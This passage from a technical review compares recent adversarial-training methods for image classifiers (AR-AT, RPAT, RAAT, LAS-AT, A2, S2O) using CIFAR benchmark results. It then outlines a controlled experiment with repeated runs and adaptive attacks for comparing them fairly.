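Larger models help most when there are enough training images. Without additional data, going from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 adds only 0.3 points under AutoAttack. With 100 million generated images, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 2.7 points. Image quality also seems to matter. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reached 70.69% with half as many generated images as the model at 66.10%.

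These comparisons are between finished models, so they do not isolate the effect of the data, just as the earlier ones did not isolate the effect of the attack. A single pass over 100 million images takes as many weight updates as 2,000 epochs of CIFAR-10, while the learned-attacker experiments usually ran for 100 to 200 epochs. If the leading models also trained for longer, some of their advantage comes from the extra computation. Still, baseline differences like those above are too small to explain the whole nine-point gap.

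None of the learned-attacker gains in the table of changes come from classifiers that also trained on generated images, so it is unknown whether the gains would persist with such images. The nearest comparison is S2O, which added 0.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy to a classifier that had already trained on a million generated images, about a third of what it added to plain PGD-AT.

### AR-AT, RPAT and RAAT

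Several recent methods change the loss to improve both clean and robust accuracy. They are closer to S2O than to a learned attacker, and their gains are similar in size.

AR-AT penalizes differences between the classifier's responses to clean and perturbed images. It also blocks part of the penalty's gradient, so the penalty conflicts less with classifying the image.

RPAT (robust perception adversarial training), Wang and Liu's method, encourages the classifier's logits to change steadily between the clean image and the perturbed one. It penalizes the classifier if the logits for the image halfway between the two are not also halfway. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4 on the clean image and 1 on the perturbed image. At the halfway point it should be 2.5. If it is 3.5 instead, the logit falls by 0.5 over the first half and by 2.5 over the second, and the penalty pushes the classifier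 to make the two drops more equal.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAAT (robust alignment adversarial training), which weakens the attack on images near the decision boundary and adds a penalty based on two augmented versions of each image, such as two different crops. RAAT attacks both versions and blends the results. The penalty encourages the classifier's prediction for this blend to match the blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack.

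| Method | Base method | Dataset and network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | PGD-AT | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 86.06 → 90.89 | 46.26 → 50.77 |
| AR-AT | PGD-AT | CIFAR-100 | 59.83 → 72.51 | 23.94 → 24.18 |
| RPAT | PGD-AT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.20 | 46.74 → 48.00 |
| RPAT | PGD-AT | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 → 58.22 | 25.02 → 24.88 |
| RPAT | ReBAT | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.25 → 86.76 | 54.78 → 54.97 |
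| RAAT | PGD-AT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 |
| RAAT | PGD-AT | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 |
| RAAT | ReBAT | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 82.09 → 82.76 | 50.72 → 51.65 |

The gains Jin and colleagues list for AR-AT look the largest, but its CIFAR-10 baseline is the weakest PGD-AT in the earlier comparison. Compared with Wu's PGD-AT, AR-AT has 4.8 points higher clean accuracy and 1.8 points lower robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, almost all of the gain is in clean accuracy. AR-AT therefore mainly helps a robust classifier stay accurate on ordinary images. It does this better than any other learned attacker here except Robustness-via-Synthesis, which lost much more robustness.

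RPAT and RAAT have the same ResNet-18 baseline scores, which makes them easier to compare. RAAT has 0.49 points more clean accuracy and 0.06 points less AutoAttack accuracy, so the two perform about equally. Wang and colleagues report a larger advantage for RAAT when both methods build on ReBAT, but they list RPAT at 50.75% under AutoAttack, whereas Wang and Liu had reported 51.00% for their version on the same network. With the higher figure, RAAT's lead falls from 0.90 points to 0.65. Baseline figures can differ even between closely related studies, as in these two papers, which share two researchers.

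RAAT's penalty also needs perturbed copies of two versions of every image, so it should take roughly twice as much attack computation as PGD-AT. Wang and colleagues say efficiency is still a problem. A2 and S2O achieve about the same gains and add much less to training time.

One of RAAT's preliminary experiments is relevant to attackers that choose settings for each image. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified boundary images, which the classifier labels correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and some settings raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other images made the classifier much less robust.

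A simple rule that spares the boundary images may therefore give some of the benefit that LAS-AT gets from its strategy network. GAIRAT does the opposite and gives those images the most weight. Jia and colleagues did not report which images received mild attacks from their network, so it is unclear whether the network learned a similar rule.

### Which results other groups have checked

Other researchers have tested three of the methods, with mixed results. Dong and colleagues could not reproduce L2L's published accuracy, though their different settings and generator design may partly explain this. Lin's experiments supported FGSM-SDI at the usual budget, but it collapsed at 16/255. The LORE paper confirmed that S2O gains over PGD-AT, but only under PGD and from a weak baseline.

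The training results given here for LAS-AT and A2 come from the groups that proposed them. Independent runs would be most valuable for these two methods because they have the best AutoAttack evidence among the learned attackers. Both have public code, but the LAS-AT paper and code leave the attack ranges and the update interval unclear, so anyone replicating it would first need to settle those.

More recent work on image classifiers has often improved parts of training other than the attack. RPAT and the 2026 version of S2O add penalties, RAAT adds a penalty and a hand-set rule for the budget, and A3 adds trainable parts to the classifier. All four still compute their training perturbations with ordinary gradient attacks. Like A2, A3 uses the Gumbel-softmax, but to choose which channels of the classifier to rescale. Gonçalves and colleagues also mention CFA, which adapts the attack settings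 to each class, whereas LAS-AT chooses them for each image.

### What a fair comparison would need

The published results leave out the runs that would separate a learned choice from everything that comes with it. One experiment could supply them by training the same architecture on the same images, for the same number of epochs, with these versions of the attack or loss:

| Training run | What it tests |
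|---|---|
| PGD with 10 steps | Common baseline |
| PGD with 14 steps | Benefit of LAS-AT's additional computation |
| PGD with random settings for each image, from LAS-AT's range | Benefit of varied settings |
| PGD with a budget that rises on a fixed schedule | Benefit of larger budgets late in training |
| PGD with weaker attacks on boundary images | Benefit of a simple rule for each image |
| LAS-AT | Benefit of learning the settings |
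| A2 with an untrained attacker | Benefit of mixing attack operations |
| A2 | Benefit of learning the operations |
| S2O | Benefit of the penalty with PGD unchanged |

Training with 14 PGD steps takes about 36% longer than with ten, close to the 40% that LAS-AT adds. S2O adds 19%, so its matching baseline would have 12 steps. The random settings should have the same average budget as the settings LAS-AT chooses, because otherwise the two runs would differ in attack strength as well as in whether the settings are learned. The budget schedule should follow LAS-AT's average budget as it changes during training.

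Each run should appear once with PGD-AT as the base method and once with TRADES and AWP combined. The second base matters because S2O's AutoAttack gain disappeared with it, and it is the strongest base method in the table of changes, with 56.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A third version trained with generated images would show whether any gains remain when the classifier has enough data.

One run per method is not enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.37 points over three runs. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.42 points, so a true gain of half a point would often go undetected. With five runs per method, the standard error falls to 0.19 points and the same gain becomes fairly easy to detect. Checkpoints should be chosen using held-out training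 images, so that no method benefits from a chance peak in test accuracy. Rice and colleagues showed that this is possible with little drawback.

The main comparison should be based on AutoAttack, supplemented by at least one adaptive attack. Researchers design an adaptive attack against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. Croce and colleagues treat the two as complementary, because a defence can overfit to a standard test. They also point out that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and follow no fixed procedure.

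One natural way to test classifiers trained with learned attackers is to train a new A2 attacker with the C&W loss against each finished classifier, or to compute perturbations on the classifier from one run and apply them to the others. If a LAS-AT classifier resisted its own kind of attack but did worse than the baseline against these, its gain would be limited to the kind of attack it was trained on.

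The basic experiment is feasible. Training nine versions five times each would take roughly eight to eleven days for one base method, not counting the attacks used in testing. This estimate uses the training times that Jia and colleagues measured for PGD-AT and LAS-AT on a ResNet-18.
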